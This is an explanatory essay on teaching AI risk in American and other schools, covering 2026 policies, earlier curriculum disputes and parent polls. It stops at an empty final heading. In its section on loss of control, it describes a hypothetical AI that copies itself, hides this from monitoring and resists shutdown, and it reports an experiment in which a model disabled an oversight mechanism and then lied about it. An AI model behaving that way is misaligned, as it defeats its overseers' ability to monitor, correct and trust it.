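# Teaching AI risk in schools and what earlier curriculum battles predict

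## Three school disputes and the meaning of AI risk teaching

AI risk teaching in schools deals with harms from artificial intelligence (AI), ranging from a chatbot's false answer or a forged video to AI systems that people can no longer control. It is usually part of a broader subject, AI literacy, which covers how AI works, how to use it, where it fails and when not to use it. Schools began teaching AI literacy only recently, and some people want them to teach pupils about the gravest dangers as well.

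Schools have hardly begun to teach AI risk, so nobody can yet observe how parents, school boards and courts would respond. But American schools have had long fights over evolution, climate change and sex education, which produced laws, court rulings, surveys of teachers and studies of former pupils. How much we can learn from that record about AI depends on how similar the subjects are, which is hard to judge while "AI in schools" covers several different activities.

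### Teaching with AI, about AI and about its dangers

Teaching with AI means using AI to teach another subject. A teacher drafts a quiz with a chatbot, or a pupil gets hints from one on an algebra problem, and the lesson is still about algebra. Teaching about AI covers the technology itself, including how a program learns patterns from examples and why it sometimes makes things up. Teaching about AI's dangers is narrower still and covers the harm the technology does or might do.

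A school can do any of these without the others. For example, it can give every pupil a chatbot without explaining how it works, or spend a term on how chatbots work without using them in class. The European Commission and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, allowed for this in the AI literacy framework they published in June 2026. Rowe (2026), in *Empowering Learners for the Age of AI*, writes that the framework includes offline activities that need no AI tools and treats refusing to use AI as a choice that can be responsible and informed.

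"AI literacy" can mean different things in different schools. In *Schools are starting to teach AI literacy*, a report for the Associated Press, Gecker and Bynum (2026) found no single definition in use. The chatbot makers OpenAI, Google and Anthropic offer schools training in how to use their products. Many educators want the term to cover more than that, and Rebecca Winthrop of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told the reporters that good AI literacy includes "knowing when not to use it." The European Commission's *New AI Literacy Framework helps schools prepare learners* lists the lack of a shared definition among the obstacles schools face. Under the definition in the OECD's *Empowering Learners for the Age of AI*, pupils should be able to make informed decisions about the opportunities and risks that AI presents to themselves and others. This officially includes risk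 in the subject but doesn't specify which risks to teach or how much time they deserve.

Mixing up the activities has practical consequences. In *Headlines Warn of an AI Apocalypse. How Should Schools Respond?*, an article in the trade newspaper Education Week, Klein (2026) raised the possibility that frightening news about AI would lead schools to pause and review the technology more carefully. That is reasonable for classroom software but a bit odd as a response to a warning of catastrophe. Dropping a chatbot barely changes the odds of a catastrophe and teaches pupils nothing about the warning they saw in the news.

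Different kinds of AI risk also need to be considered separately, because parents may complain at a school board meeting about lessons on some kinds but not others.

Everyday harms are those pupils meet in ordinary use. Gecker and Bynum watched a training session in Charleston, South Carolina, where an instructor asked an AI tool for a map of the world. The map spelled Mali as "Mail" and labelled Egypt "Sopth", and the instructor recommended the demonstration to anyone who wants children not to trust such tools too much. Deepfakes (realistic fake images, recordings or videos of real people) and dependence on chatbots are also everyday harms. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a research review that over 100 experts helped produce, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) put the number of people using AI "companion" apps in the tens of millions. A small share of those users showed signs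 of growing loneliness and spending less time with other people.

Misuse means that somebody sets out to do serious harm and AI makes it easier. A criminal gang that has a model write the code for breaking into a hospital's computers is a plain example. Bengio and colleagues report that criminal groups and attackers with links to governments already use AI in their operations. They also report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they couldn't rule out that the models would help a novice make a biological or chemical weapon. (Strictly speaking, a malicious deepfake is misuse too. It sits better with the everyday harms here because pupils come across deepfakes at school, and occasionally make them.)

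Loss of control is the danger that divides people most. Bengio and colleagues define it as a situation in which one or more AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Suppose a company gives an AI system full access to its data centres, and the system copies itself to outside machines, hides the copying from monitoring software and keeps running after engineers try to shut it down. To do this, the system would need the ability to undermine human control, a tendency to use that ability, and a setting that allowed it to. Researchers have seen parts of this behaviour in laboratories. In one experiment, a model instructed to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated oversight mechanism, then gave false answers about what it had done.

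Experts disagree about how likely the full scenario is. Some find outcomes as bad as human extinction plausible, while others think AI will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Bengio and colleagues judged that the systems they reviewed could not yet cause a loss of control, but their evidence predates December 2025. They also reported that the length of task AI systems can carry out alone had been doubling about every seven months, so their judgement is likely to go out of date quickly.

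Their review sorts risks by cause, into malicious use, malfunctions and "systemic" effects on society, so a garbled map and a loss of human control both count as malfunctions. That may suit researchers, but it seems like the wrong grouping for predicting what happens in schools. A parent who is delighted that a teacher showed the class a silly map may feel quite differently about a lesson on human extinction.

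### Who decides what pupils learn

In the United States, the national government mostly doesn't decide what schools teach. Under the federal law *20 USC 1232a* (OpenJurist), no federal education programme authorises officials to exercise "any direction, supervision, or control over the curriculum" of a school, or over its choice of textbooks. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights (2025), a coalition of advocacy groups, has collected similar clauses from the act that set up the Department of Education and from the main federal law on schools. A president or Congress that wanted every American pupil to learn about AI risk could encourage it and pay for materials, but could not simply order it under these laws.

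The states have the power that the federal government lacks, and they use it chiefly through state standards, which list what pupils should know and be able to do in each subject and grade. *The Costs of Canceling Darwin* (Arold, 2022) describes how states usually set them. A committee of teachers and other interested people, occasionally including scientists, writes a draft. The state board of education then holds hearings, reads written comments from parents, scientists and religious groups, and votes. The board adopts the standards in 45 states, according to *About State Boards of Education*, published by the boards' national association, NASBE. Voters elect some board members, and governors or other officials appoint the rest.

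Standards say what pupils should learn and leave most decisions about how to teach it to others. In South Dakota, for example, the state board sets curriculum requirements for all schools but may not prescribe a specific curriculum or method of instruction, according to *BOES Duties, Powers, Responsibilities Overview*, a summary by the board's president (Perkins, 2026). Guidance, unlike standards, is only advice. Gecker and Bynum counted 37 states with official AI guidance in August 2026, and a school in one of those states may use the guidance as a blueprint or ignore it.

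Some states also control textbooks through adoption, the state's formal approval of books that its schools may or should buy. NASBE's *What Role Do States Play in Selecting K-12 Textbooks?* counts 19 such states. Among them, Tennessee and Nevada require districts to choose from the state's list or seek a waiver, while Texas and New Mexico only recommend books. In other states, the local school board, which runs the public schools of a town or county, chooses the textbooks. The Education Commission of the States' *State Information Request Textbook Adoption Policies* notes that Colorado's constitution forbids the state board to prescribe textbooks and that Wyoming has a similar ban.

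Local boards then write or buy a curriculum, which is the sequence of lessons and materials, and schools fit it into a timetable. Teachers come last and have more freedom than they appear to have on paper. Even where a district has taken a book from a state list, only about a third of teachers use it regularly with little or no change, according to survey research in the same NASBE article. The rest rewrite it heavily, mix several books or make their own lessons. A topic can therefore be in the standards but hardly come up in class, or be taught without any board having voted for it.

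Parents have a separate kind of control, over whether their own child takes part in a lesson. Under an opt-out rule a child takes part unless a parent objects, while under an opt-in rule the child takes part only if a parent agrees. The difference matters because many parents never return the form. If a school sends home a letter about a lesson on AI companions and a parent forgets about it, the child attends under opt-out and misses the lesson under opt-in.

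In England, by contrast, central government writes one national curriculum, and the argument takes place mainly in a single national consultation. The Department for Education published a draft of a new curriculum, *Education for all* (2026), on 30 November 2026. The public has until 7 February 2027 to comment, the government intends to publish the final version that summer, and teaching should start in September 2028. *Major National Curriculum overhaul* (2026), the department's press release of 29 November, promised lessons on the opportunities and risks of new technologies for pupils from about 5 to 16. Its examples are all everyday harms: misinformation, bias, and the way algorithms and AI-generated content shape what people see.

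Until now, academies, which are state-funded schools outside local council control, have been free to depart from the national curriculum. More than half of England's children attend them, according to the Department for Education's *The Children’s Wellbeing Bill* (2026). Section 54 of the *Children’s Wellbeing and Schools Act 2026* (2026) ends that freedom, and Whittaker, in *Children’s wellbeing and schools act*, explains that the duty to follow the curriculum will apply once the new version is in place. People who want AI risk taught in England's classrooms, or kept out of them, will then have one document to fight over. In the United States, they would have to contest fifty sets of state decisions and then thousands of local ones.

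### What the earlier disputes were about

The dispute over evolution concerns a claim about the past, that humans developed from earlier species. Biologists agreed on this within a few decades of Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* (1859), but much of the public never accepted it. Arold cites surveys in which 98 percent of American scientists and 65 percent of adults accepted that humans evolved. Opponents first tried to ban the subject, as in the Tennessee law that led to the Scopes trial of 1925. They later asked for equal time for creation, and then for standards that emphasized evolution's supposed weaknesses.

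Lessons on climate change cover a danger that is already here and will grow. Climate scientists agree that people are warming the planet, mainly by burning coal, oil and gas, and that continued emissions will make the damage worse. Critics have questioned the human cause or the certainty of the forecasts. They have also complained that teachers frighten children or recruit them to one side of a political argument about energy.

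Sex education is mostly advice about conduct. Few people on any side deny that sex can lead to pregnancy or disease, and nearly everyone wants teenagers to have less of both. They disagree about what schools should tell teenagers. Supporters of abstinence education want schools to teach abstinence outside marriage as the expected standard, and many fear that pupils will take lessons on contraception as permission to have sex. Supporters of comprehensive sex education want pupils to learn about contraception and disease prevention too, since some will have sex whatever the school advises.

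The subject matter of AI risk teaching has little in common with that of evolution. It makes no claim about human origins and doesn't obviously contradict any scripture. It is much closer to climate education, because pupils have to take experts' word that a danger exists and may get worse. It also resembles sex education, because teachers are advising young people about something many of them already do. The European Commission puts the share of teenagers who use AI at 68 percent. In *‘Just Say No’ Didn’t Keep Teens Off Drugs*, an opinion piece in Education Week, Nurenberg (2026) argues that telling teenagers to refuse AI will fail just as the anti-drug slogan of the 1980s did. On this view, people who hate AI have all the more reason to teach AI literacy.

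AI risk teaching combines a claim about danger with advice about conduct, and the mix changes with the kind of harm. A lesson on chatbot errors or companion apps is nearly all advice, such as checking answers and noticing how many hours have gone by. Because a fifteen-year-old can do little about loss of control, a lesson on it consists almost entirely of the claim about danger. Misuse falls somewhere between. This suggests that sex education is the better guide to how the everyday lessons will fare, and climate change is the better guide for lessons on catastrophe.

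One weakness of the climate comparison is that a climate teacher can appeal to scientific agreement that people are causing the warming, while a teacher who covers loss of control has no agreed view of how likely the worst outcome is. That teacher can appeal to agreement only on narrower points, such as that current models sometimes give false answers.

Evolution is still a useful comparison because the school boards and classrooms that will deal with AI have dealt with evolution for about a century, and because there is unusually good evidence on whether official decisions about it reach pupils. Arold (2022), in *Evolution vs. Creationism in the Classroom*, could test how standards affect adult beliefs because 22 states expanded their coverage of evolution between 2000 and 2009 while 15 cut theirs.

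Disputes over contested school subjects tend to follow a similar course. First a parent, a church, an industry or a politician objects. The argument then moves to the boards that write standards and approve textbooks, and the side that loses there may go to court. After that, teachers decide what to say in class, and pupils may or may not change what they believe or do.

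## What schools teach about AI in 2026

Most of the AI rules that American school authorities adopted in 2026 cover which tools pupils may use, and very few cover what pupils should learn. A headline about a city "banning AI" therefore gives little indication of whether its pupils have lessons on AI. Opposition to chatbots in the classroom also may not be an early sign of a curriculum fight, because parents who want chatbots removed may accept lessons about their dangers, or even want more of them.

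### Rules on using AI

On 2 September 2026, about a week before term began, New York City announced a one-year pause on pupils' use of generative AI (software that produces text, images or sound on request). The city runs the country's largest school system, and the pause covers preschool through eighth grade (about age 13). Gould (2026), in *NYC public schools to ban AI for teaching students below 9th grade*, reported that it affects about 600,000 pupils, or two-thirds of the city's total.

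New York City had already reversed its policy more than once. Under the previous mayor, Eric Adams, it banned the technology and later allowed it. In March 2026 the schools chancellor, Kamar Samuels, announced a "traffic light" policy. Teachers could not use AI to decide grades, discipline or special education plans, but they could use it to plan lessons. The policy gave pupils' own use a yellow light, meaning teachers should be careful, which critics found vague. Thousands of parents then petitioned for a moratorium. In *NYC's DOE AI Ban?* (2026), written for the civic technology group BetaNYC, Hidalgo credits parents with forcing the pause and notes that most of the City Council had already endorsed one.

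The pause has many exceptions. Hidalgo lists assistive technology for pupils with disabilities, tools for pupils learning English, career programmes such as computer science, some assessments, and centrally approved e-books and coding software. Teachers may still use AI to plan lessons, translate and write messages, but not to grade work or counsel a pupil in crisis. For each of more than 38 classroom programs, the city has either dropped the program or is having its AI features switched off.

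High schools are piloting five vetted AI tools, with a limit of 50,000 pupils overall and five classes per school. If 600,000 pupils are two-thirds of the system, about 300,000 are in high school, so at most one in six can take part. The city bans companion chatbots, which simulate a friend or partner, in every grade. It also blocks ChatGPT, Claude and similar services for everyone.

Those rules govern the use of AI. For teaching about it, the city promised two 45-minute modules on AI literacy a year, in high school only. That is about 0.14 percent of a school year of 180 six-hour days. The announcement described no modules for younger pupils, the group the pause covers. A seventh-grade teacher can presumably still explain at the whiteboard why chatbots make things up, but the new policy adds no particular reason to do so.

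Florida chose to require parental permission for classroom AI rather than pause its use. Its Board of Education voted on 16 September 2026 to make school districts and charter schools add AI requirements to their internet safety policies, according to WLRN's *Florida approves statewide AI rules for K-12 schools and colleges* (2026). The main effect, according to Saunders's *Florida adopts classroom AI rules requiring parental permission* (2026), is that parents will have to opt in before their children interact directly with an AI teaching tool.

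The Florida Department of Education's *Internet Safety Policy*, in the version that went to the board, gives districts until 1 July 2027 to comply. Parents must get a plain-language notice naming the AI tool, the grades and subjects that will use it, and how pupils will interact with it. If a parent doesn't opt in, the school must offer a comparable tool without AI. The AI tools must keep records of pupils' exchanges for at least 30 days so that parents can ask to see them, and each district must publish a list of its approved tools. Tools for fifth grade and below need an additional review.

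New York City and Florida often disagree about education, but they agree about companion chatbots. Florida's districts may not deploy AI that simulates friendship or an emotional relationship with a pupil, uses humanlike features to keep the pupil talking, or is designed to meet a pupil's social or emotional needs.

Florida requires parental permission for pupils to use AI tools, but not for lessons about AI. A Florida teacher could print the garbled world map from the Charleston training session and have the class hunt for errors without permission, because no pupil uses the tool. If the pupils ask a chatbot for maps themselves, the teacher needs permission from each parent. In New York, a sixth-grade teacher could also hand out the printed map, but the pupils couldn't use a chatbot to make their own. The hands-on version is probably more memorable, and both sets of rules make it harder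 to teach.

Florida also requires the tools to be both accurate and "viewpoint neutral". Chatbots should be able to do both for most homework, but the requirements may conflict when a pupil asks whether humans developed from earlier species. An accurate answer would support one side of a dispute that has divided school boards for a century, and the rule doesn't define neutrality in a way that settles how the chatbot should respond.

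Other states have mostly told districts to write their own policies. The trade news site K-12 Dive reports that such requirements recently took effect in Idaho, Maryland, Oklahoma and Virginia, after similar laws in Ohio and Tennessee. Oklahoma's law lets parents opt a child out, the reverse of Florida's opt-in default.

Official guidance has also spread quickly. Ballotpedia's *AI guidance issued by state departments of education* counted 27 states with guidance in August 2025, and the Associated Press counted 37 a year later, though the two may have counted differently. This guidance is also largely about using AI. Illinois, for example, published advice on fitting AI into teaching and school operations while keeping teachers central (Illinois State Board of Education, *ISBE Releases Statewide Guidance on Artificial Intelligence in Schools*, 2026). Much of this advice seems not to reach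 classrooms. In a Gallup and Walton Family Foundation survey released in May and cited by K-12 Dive, 82 percent of teachers said they had received no formal guidance on using AI in their jobs.

### Maryland's law on teaching about AI

Maryland has gone further than New York or Florida towards adding AI to the curriculum. The Maryland General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Ready Schools Act* (2026) requires the state education department to include AI literacy in the state's computer science and workforce preparation standards by 1 June 2027. The standards run from kindergarten to the end of high school. The bill caused little controversy. LegiScan's *MD SB720* (2026) records final votes of 129 to 8 in the House and 45 to 0 in the Senate, and the governor approved it on 26 May.

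The act also requires each district to adopt a policy on using AI within 120 days of the state's guidance, appoint a coordinator and judge tools against a state rubric. An assistant state superintendent told the TV station WBOC that the deadline for these policies was 22 October. So Maryland's districts had to set their rules on using AI more than seven months before the state has to finish its standards for teaching about it.

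The version of the act that the Senate passed in March defines "artificial intelligence" but not "AI literacy", so the people who write the standards will decide which risks pupils learn about. The subject in which AI is taught may influence their choice. Computer science lends itself to lessons on how a model works and where it fails. Teachers of civics or health might be more inclined to discuss who controls the technology, or how companion apps affect lonely teenagers.

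Teachers get more detail than pupils do. Their training has to cover how AI works, its ethics, privacy, security, academic integrity and ways to avoid overdependence. The Maryland Department of Legislative Services' *Fiscal and Policy Note* (2026), an official estimate for the matching House bill, put the state's first-year cost for all this at $610,100, which covers three employees and $150,000 of outside help with the first training module. Maryland has nearly 900,000 public school pupils, so the state will spend less than a dollar on each that year, although districts may have to spend a good deal more of their own money.

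The act also sets up a temporary body, the Maryland AI Education Collaborative, to advise the state board. By 1 January 2027 it must recommend a process for regularly updating the state's standards to address AI. The original bill gave it the more concrete job of compiling examples of AI in the curriculum for elementary, middle and high schools and for every subject required for graduation, but senators took that out. The collaborative has seats for parents, pupils, unions and computer science teachers, among others, but none specifically for AI safety researchers.

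From December 2027, Maryland's collaborative must report on the level and quality of "the use of artificial intelligence in instruction" and, separately, on "the instruction on artificial intelligence". If it does this properly, the state will have evidence of how much teaching about AI goes on, which a count of approved tools can't provide. But *Deadline for AI Policies in Local Schools Approaches in Maryland* (2026), published on Conduit Street, the blog of the state's association of counties, reported in September that the collaborative did not appear to have met.

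### The dangers that official texts name

Florida's rule and Maryland's act deal with everyday harms and don't mention loss of control or catastrophe. Florida's list includes undisclosed monitoring of pupils, social scoring, psychological profiling, the sale of pupils' data, plagiarism, and chatbots that pose as friends. Maryland's list is the one for teacher training, and its most distinctive item is overdependence. Maryland's separate guidance to districts covers data privacy, bias and keeping instruction "human-centered", according to the University of Maryland College of Education's *Maryland School Districts Face Fall Deadline to Set AI Policies*.

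Maryland's legislators got a longer list of AI issues than its teachers did. An appendix to the fiscal note mentions cheating, the electricity and water that data centres use, deepfakes, unreliable content, copyright, privacy, insurers' use of AI to screen claims, and job losses, and describes these as only a few of the issues. It does not mention that some experts think AI could escape human control.

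Florida's rule is about software in schools, so its omission of human extinction is less revealing than Maryland's. The Florida rule's one reference to teaching about risk is a requirement that teachers and administrators have training in "AI risks, limitations, safety, and compliance". This could include the gravest risks, but the rest of the rule suggests that officials had data protection and wrong answers in mind. Maryland's act concerns what pupils learn, so its omission is better evidence of what legislators thought AI literacy was for. But the act doesn't rule anything out, and the standards could go beyond it.

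Guidance elsewhere is also broad enough to let teachers choose which risks to cover. California's guidance, as quoted by Ballotpedia, says it is essential that teachers and pupils "demystify this technology" and refers to a conceptual knowledge of its benefits and potential risks. The AI literacy framework from the OECD and the European Commission refers to risks to oneself and others. Under either phrase, a teacher could defend a lesson on loss of control or one spent entirely on passwords and false citations, which is the safer choice for anyone worried about complaints.

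Neither the Florida rule nor the Maryland act requires a course on AI safety as researchers use the term, which would cover why a system might pursue the wrong goal or how engineers test whether it will accept being shut down. Any school that offers one does so on its own initiative. By contrast, state standards already covered evolution at the time of the fights that researchers have studied, so opponents had an official text to attack. Florida's AI rule has no passage on loss of control to challenge, so someone who objects to a lesson on it will have to complain about the teacher.

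### Lessons and frameworks outside the United States

The OECD and European Commission framework has no legal force in classrooms, since EU member countries decide what their schools teach. It may have more influence through PISA, the OECD's international test of fifteen-year-olds, which is due to assess media and AI literacy in 2029. Governments watch their PISA results closely, and a ministry that expects a test on AI has a reason to schedule lessons on it beforehand.

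A test of this kind will probably favour everyday harms. An examiner can show a pupil a false news story or an invented source and mark whether the pupil notices. An answer about how likely people are to lose control of AI is much harder to mark, because experts disagree so widely. A fair question could ask why they disagree, but that takes longer to write and score. If schools teach to the test, they will get better at teaching children to check a chatbot's claims but have little reason to go further.

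China strictly limits pupils' use of AI and requires schools to teach about it. In May 2025 its Ministry of Education issued guidelines on AI education and separate guidelines on pupils' use of generative AI. The guidelines on use bar primary school pupils from using open-ended generators on their own and give older pupils more freedom. Beijing's education authority has required at least eight hours of AI lessons a year since September 2025. New York places a similar restriction on younger pupils but gives them no AI lessons, while its high-school pupils get two modules a year.

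Estonia's national programme, AI Leap, started in September 2025 with a plan to give about 20,000 pupils in the tenth and eleventh grades access to AI tools and to train their teachers. It is based on the assumption that teenagers will use chatbots anyway, so they should learn to use them well at school. England's draft curriculum is closer to China's approach in that it makes AI something to study and doesn't depend on every pupil having a chatbot.

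The three countries differ widely on access, but in each one a national authority made the decision. What American pupils get depends on where they live. A twelve-year-old in Baltimore should eventually have AI literacy in Maryland's standards, while one in Brooklyn faces a pause and has not been promised a module.

### How schools responded to the headlines of September 2026

Klein raised the possibility of a pause and review in an Education Week article published on 22 September. A month later, the training company AccuTrain shared the article with its readers in *How Should Schools Respond to Alarms of an AI Apocalypse?* (2026), and framed the issue as whether fear of AI would fuel the growing pushback against too much technology in schools. Both framings concern the software schools use, not what pupils should learn.

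Those headlines don't explain the restrictions. New York announced its pause after months of petitions, almost three weeks before Klein's article appeared, and Florida's board voted six days before the article. The recorded reasons are also more ordinary. In *Preparing Students for an AI-Shaped World*, Cruz (2026), a superintendent elsewhere in New York State, described the city as reviewing its tools for safety, privacy, transparency and instructional value. Gould reported that parents were campaigning against screens in general. Alarm about catastrophe may have added to the backlash, which was well under way without it. In early August, Kotran (2026), in *An AI backlash is brewing*, relayed one superintendent's complaint that, to deal with parents, "we're rewinding two years of work." He added that pupils were pushing back even harder than their parents.

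Some of the advice to schools was to calm down. Baule (2026), in *Beyond the Panic*, urged school leaders to place the alarm about AI within the history of earlier panics over technology. That history is instructive, since adults have worried about nearly every new medium that children enjoyed. But pupils who study AI alongside past panics will tend to conclude that this one will pass too, whereas comparing it with nuclear weapons will tend to lead them to the opposite conclusion. Much of the disagreement among experts is about which comparison fits, so a teacher who offers only one has more or less answered the question for the pupils.

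Others objected to the bans themselves. Renteria, the chief program officer of Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that advises families on technology, compared them to abstinence-only sex education in *Pause AI in Schools. But Not Before You Do This First* (October 2026). She argued that a ban may slow down a pupil who wants an easy answer but won't keep that pupil away from AI, so schools should make sure pupils have the skills to handle it. Nurenberg had made much the same case in September with his comparison to anti-drug slogans.

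A ban on chatbots resembles abstinence education only where the school also withholds information about them. Sex education of every kind involves teaching about sex, so its closest equivalent is a lesson on AI, which a school can give without letting pupils use chatbots. New York's high schools don't fit that description very well, because they have two modules on AI. Its elementary and middle schools come closer, because the city has paused their pupils' use of the tools and has not announced any lessons on AI for them.

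## How a school subject becomes contested

American textbooks covered evolution for decades before anyone seriously tried to ban it. Most children left school too early to take a biology class, so few parents had a reason to care. Public high school enrollment then grew from about 200,000 in 1890 to about two million in 1920. In Tennessee, it grew roughly fivefold between 1910 and the Scopes trial of 1925. Families who read Genesis as history now had teenagers learning biology from teachers paid with their taxes.

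### How the three campaigns began

Those families had help turning their complaint into a campaign. The World's Christian Fundamentals Association, which the Baptist minister William Bell Riley founded in 1919, supplied speakers and allies across the country. William Jennings Bryan, three times the Democratic candidate for president, brought fame and an argument that could appeal to people who cared little about theology: "The hand that writes the paycheck rules the school." On this view, voters could decide what schools taught even if every biologist disagreed. Kentucky's House rejected a ban on teaching evolution by a single vote in 1922. Legislators in at least 20 states considered bans during the 1920s, but only a few states passed one.

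Religious identity has kept the dispute over evolution going. According to *Lessons from the Social Psychology of Evolution Warfare* (2010), 44 percent of Americans told Gallup in 1982 that God created humans in roughly their present form within the past 10,000 years, and the figure had barely changed by 2007. In a 2009 survey, 57 percent of white evangelical Protestants said humans had always existed in their present form, against 11 percent of people with no religious affiliation. Among 665 Florida students training to teach, the importance of religion in their lives predicted their views on evolution better than their basic science literacy did.

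Opponents of evolution also built permanent organisations, so a parent who dislikes a biology lesson today can use existing arguments against it. Answers in Genesis, a creationist group, opened a museum near Cincinnati at a reported cost of $27 million. The Discovery Institute, which promotes intelligent design, produced 25 books in the first five years of its programme on the subject.

The fight over sex education started with an attack on the Sex Information and Education Council of the United States (SIECUS), which advised schools and published study guides but taught no classes. The physician Mary Calderone had helped found it in 1964. In 1968 the Christian Crusade, an anti-communist ministry in Oklahoma, published a pamphlet against SIECUS called *Is the School House the Proper Place to Teach Raw Sex?* The John Birch Society, a much larger anti-communist group, joined the campaign in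 1969 and set up local committees under the name Movement to Restore Decency.

Opponents of sex education mainly argued that parents and churches, not schools, should teach children morals. In their view, a teacher who described contraception without condemning sex outside marriage was already teaching a moral position. This argument is hard to answer with evidence because a parent can accept everything the teacher says about pregnancy and still think the teacher shouldn't be the one teaching it.

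In Anaheim, California, opponents of a well-known sex education course won seats on the school board, and the district cut the course back. Yet about seven in ten American adults told Gallup in 1969 that they approved of sex education in schools. Few people voted in the school board election, so the opponents could win by caring more about it than their neighbours did, without changing national opinion.

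Climate change became contested in a different order, first in industry and national politics and then in the classroom. In 1989 oil, coal and car companies formed the Global Climate Coalition to oppose limits on emissions. In 1998, a few months after governments agreed to cut emissions under a treaty called the Kyoto Protocol, a group convened by the American Petroleum Institute drafted a plan to publicise uncertainties in climate science. The plan included materials for schools, because its drafters reasoned that teachers and pupils who had heard about the uncertainties would help to block future treaties.

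Around the same time, Americans began to divide by party over climate change. In 1997, just under half of Democrats and Republicans alike told Gallup that the effects of global warming had begun. By 2008, about three-quarters of Democrats said so, compared with about two in five Republicans. It is hard to say how much of this the industry caused, because Republican politicians were also turning against emissions limits and voters tend to follow their party's leaders. Climate was already a partisan subject in the 2010s, when many states considered new science standards that covered it. Wyoming, the largest coal-producing state, briefly barred its state board of education from spending money to review them.

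In each case, somebody felt that the lessons threatened an identity or an interest, such as a faith, parental authority or the sale of coal. An organisation spread the complaint from town to town. There was also a local target, such as a textbook, a course or a draft standard, that an angry parent could raise at a meeting. These three conditions come only from subjects that became contested, so we can't use them to estimate how often a subject meets all three without becoming contested. They are more useful for identifying which conditions AI risk teaching still lacks.

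### What opponents of AI lessons have and lack

Parents have already organised around AI. *Agency in the Algorithm* (2026), a report by the education nonprofit Bellwether, found that parents were organising around children's use of technology before AI added to their concern. In May the National Parents Union (2026), an advocacy group with more than 1,800 affiliated parent organisations, launched an online tool that helps families send personalised messages about classroom AI to principals, superintendents, governors and lawmakers.

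Disputes over AI in schools also have local targets, but those targets are products. New Mexico initially required schools to test the reading of five- to seven-year-olds with Amira, a program that uses AI to listen to children read aloud. Parents in Santa Fe and Albuquerque organised against it, 35 state lawmakers wrote to ask what happens to the voice recordings, and districts can now opt out. In *Will Kids Pay the Price for AI Panic?*, Casap, a former Google executive, complains that people are treating a useful reading test as if it were ChatGPT. He may be right about the test, but his account also shows how quickly parents' local worries about privacy can change state policy.

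These groups mostly want less technology in school. The advocates in Klein (2026), *Banning AI Alone Won't Snuff Out the 'TechLash,' Parent Advocates Say*, also want limits on screen time and on platforms such as YouTube. Those aims are compatible with a printed lesson on why chatbots give false answers, but a lesson that requires every child to open an account with an AI company might conflict with all of them.

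AI risk teaching most clearly lacks a threat to anyone's identity. No large church teaches that chatbots are reliable, and few parents would feel insulted to hear that a deepfake can fool people. The argument about morals could apply more easily. A teacher who tells fourteen-year-olds that an AI companion is a poor substitute for a friend is giving advice about how to live, and some parents may want to give that advice themselves or may disagree with it.

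### What parents told pollsters in 2026

Two polls published in the autumn of 2026 appear to contradict each other. In the National Parents Union's *Protect and Prepare, Not Ban and Abandon* (2026), 85 percent of parents supported a policy listed as "Schools teach students about AI safety" and 77 percent supported "Schools teach students to use AI tools effectively." The polling firm Echelon Insights surveyed 1,528 parents of public school pupils online from 7 to 11 September.

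*Politically Divided Parents Find Common Ground in Concerns About AI in Schools* (Terry, 2026) reported in November that 56 percent of parents want schools to "fully block students' use of AI" and another quarter want less AI in schools than there is now. YouGov surveyed 2,000 parents of school-age children in July for the Institute for Family Studies, a think tank that promotes marriage and family life, to produce these figures.

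Both results can be true, because a school can teach about chatbots without letting pupils use them, just as it can with alcohol. In the National Parents Union's own poll, 71 percent of parents supported the policy "Ban student use of AI chatbots during the school day" and 77 percent supported lessons on effective use, so at least 48 percent must have backed both. The same calculation across the two polls gives at least 41 percent who want AI safety taught and pupils' use blocked, though this is only a rough guide because the polls questioned different parents.

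The answers also depend heavily on the question:

| Poll | Who answered | What they said |
|---|---|---|
| National Parents Union, May 2026 | Parents of public school pupils | About 1 in 8 said schools should stay away from AI altogether |
| EdChoice, spring 2026 | School parents | 60% supported the use of AI in the classroom |
| Institute for Family Studies, July 2026 | 2,000 parents | 75% supported a pause on introducing AI into schools |
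| Change Research, July 2026 | 2,006 registered voters | Support ran from 12% to 63%, depending on the use of AI |

The 60 percent in EdChoice's *End of School Year Survey* and the 56 percent who want AI blocked look especially hard to reconcile. They add up to 116 percent, so if both describe the same population, at least 16 percent of parents support AI in the classroom but want pupils kept off it. Those parents may have been thinking of teachers who use AI to plan lessons, or many parents may not have thought about it much and respond to the wording of the question. The wide range in Change Research's *80% Support Banning or Restricting Phones in Schools* (2026) fits either explanation. Opinion is also still changing. In *Americans Grow More Skeptical of AI in K-12 Schools, Poll Finds*, Prothero (2025) reported that support for some popular uses of AI in schools had fallen since the year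 before, while EdChoice found that parents' support for AI in classrooms rose five points between November 2025 and the following spring.

Each sponsor also emphasises the numbers that suit it. The National Parents Union wants AI taught, and it calls parents who favour bans "a rounding error." It cites the 1 percent who want no screen time for learning and the 11 percent who want none in kindergarten to second grade, but those figures come from questions about screens in general. The Institute for Family Studies runs a campaign on families and technology. *Parents Support Pausing AI in Schools By 3-to-1* (2026), which it published, reports that the survey asked whether parents would support or oppose "a policy to pause the introduction of AI into schools." Seventy-five percent supported the pause, 25 percent opposed it and nobody was unsure, which suggests that parents had to choose one or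 the other.

Supporters of AI risk teaching are most likely to quote the 85 percent figure, and they should be careful with it. Researchers use "AI safety" to include keeping powerful systems under human control, but a parent who has heard of road safety and internet safety probably takes it to mean using AI safely. Keri Rodrigues, who co-founded the National Parents Union, seems to have the parent's meaning in mind. She says in Rubin, *Most Parents Want Students to Use AI in School*, that children should learn what AI is, how to use it responsibly and why turning to chatbots for companionship is dangerous. Rubin also links to the group's announcement of the poll, whose headline describes parents as rejecting an "AI doom narrative." The poll therefore seems to be poor evidence that parents want lessons on human extinction.

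Other surveys also suggest that parents worry about everyday harms. In Child Trends' *Parents Want Schools to Teach Responsible AI*, more than a quarter of the 720 parents surveyed chose academic honesty as their top concern about AI in middle and high school. In a survey of 2,290 mothers covered by Education Week (2026), many worried that schools rely too much on technology but still wanted their children to learn to use AI for their careers.

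Parents who support lessons on AI may still want a say in the details. *AI Readiness in U.S. Schools* (2026), a survey of 1,029 parents and 1,019 educators, found that parents want more transparency and a voice in how schools teach AI. People who write these lessons should take that seriously, because even supportive parents may be furious if they only learn about the lessons afterwards.

### Whether AI risk divides the parties

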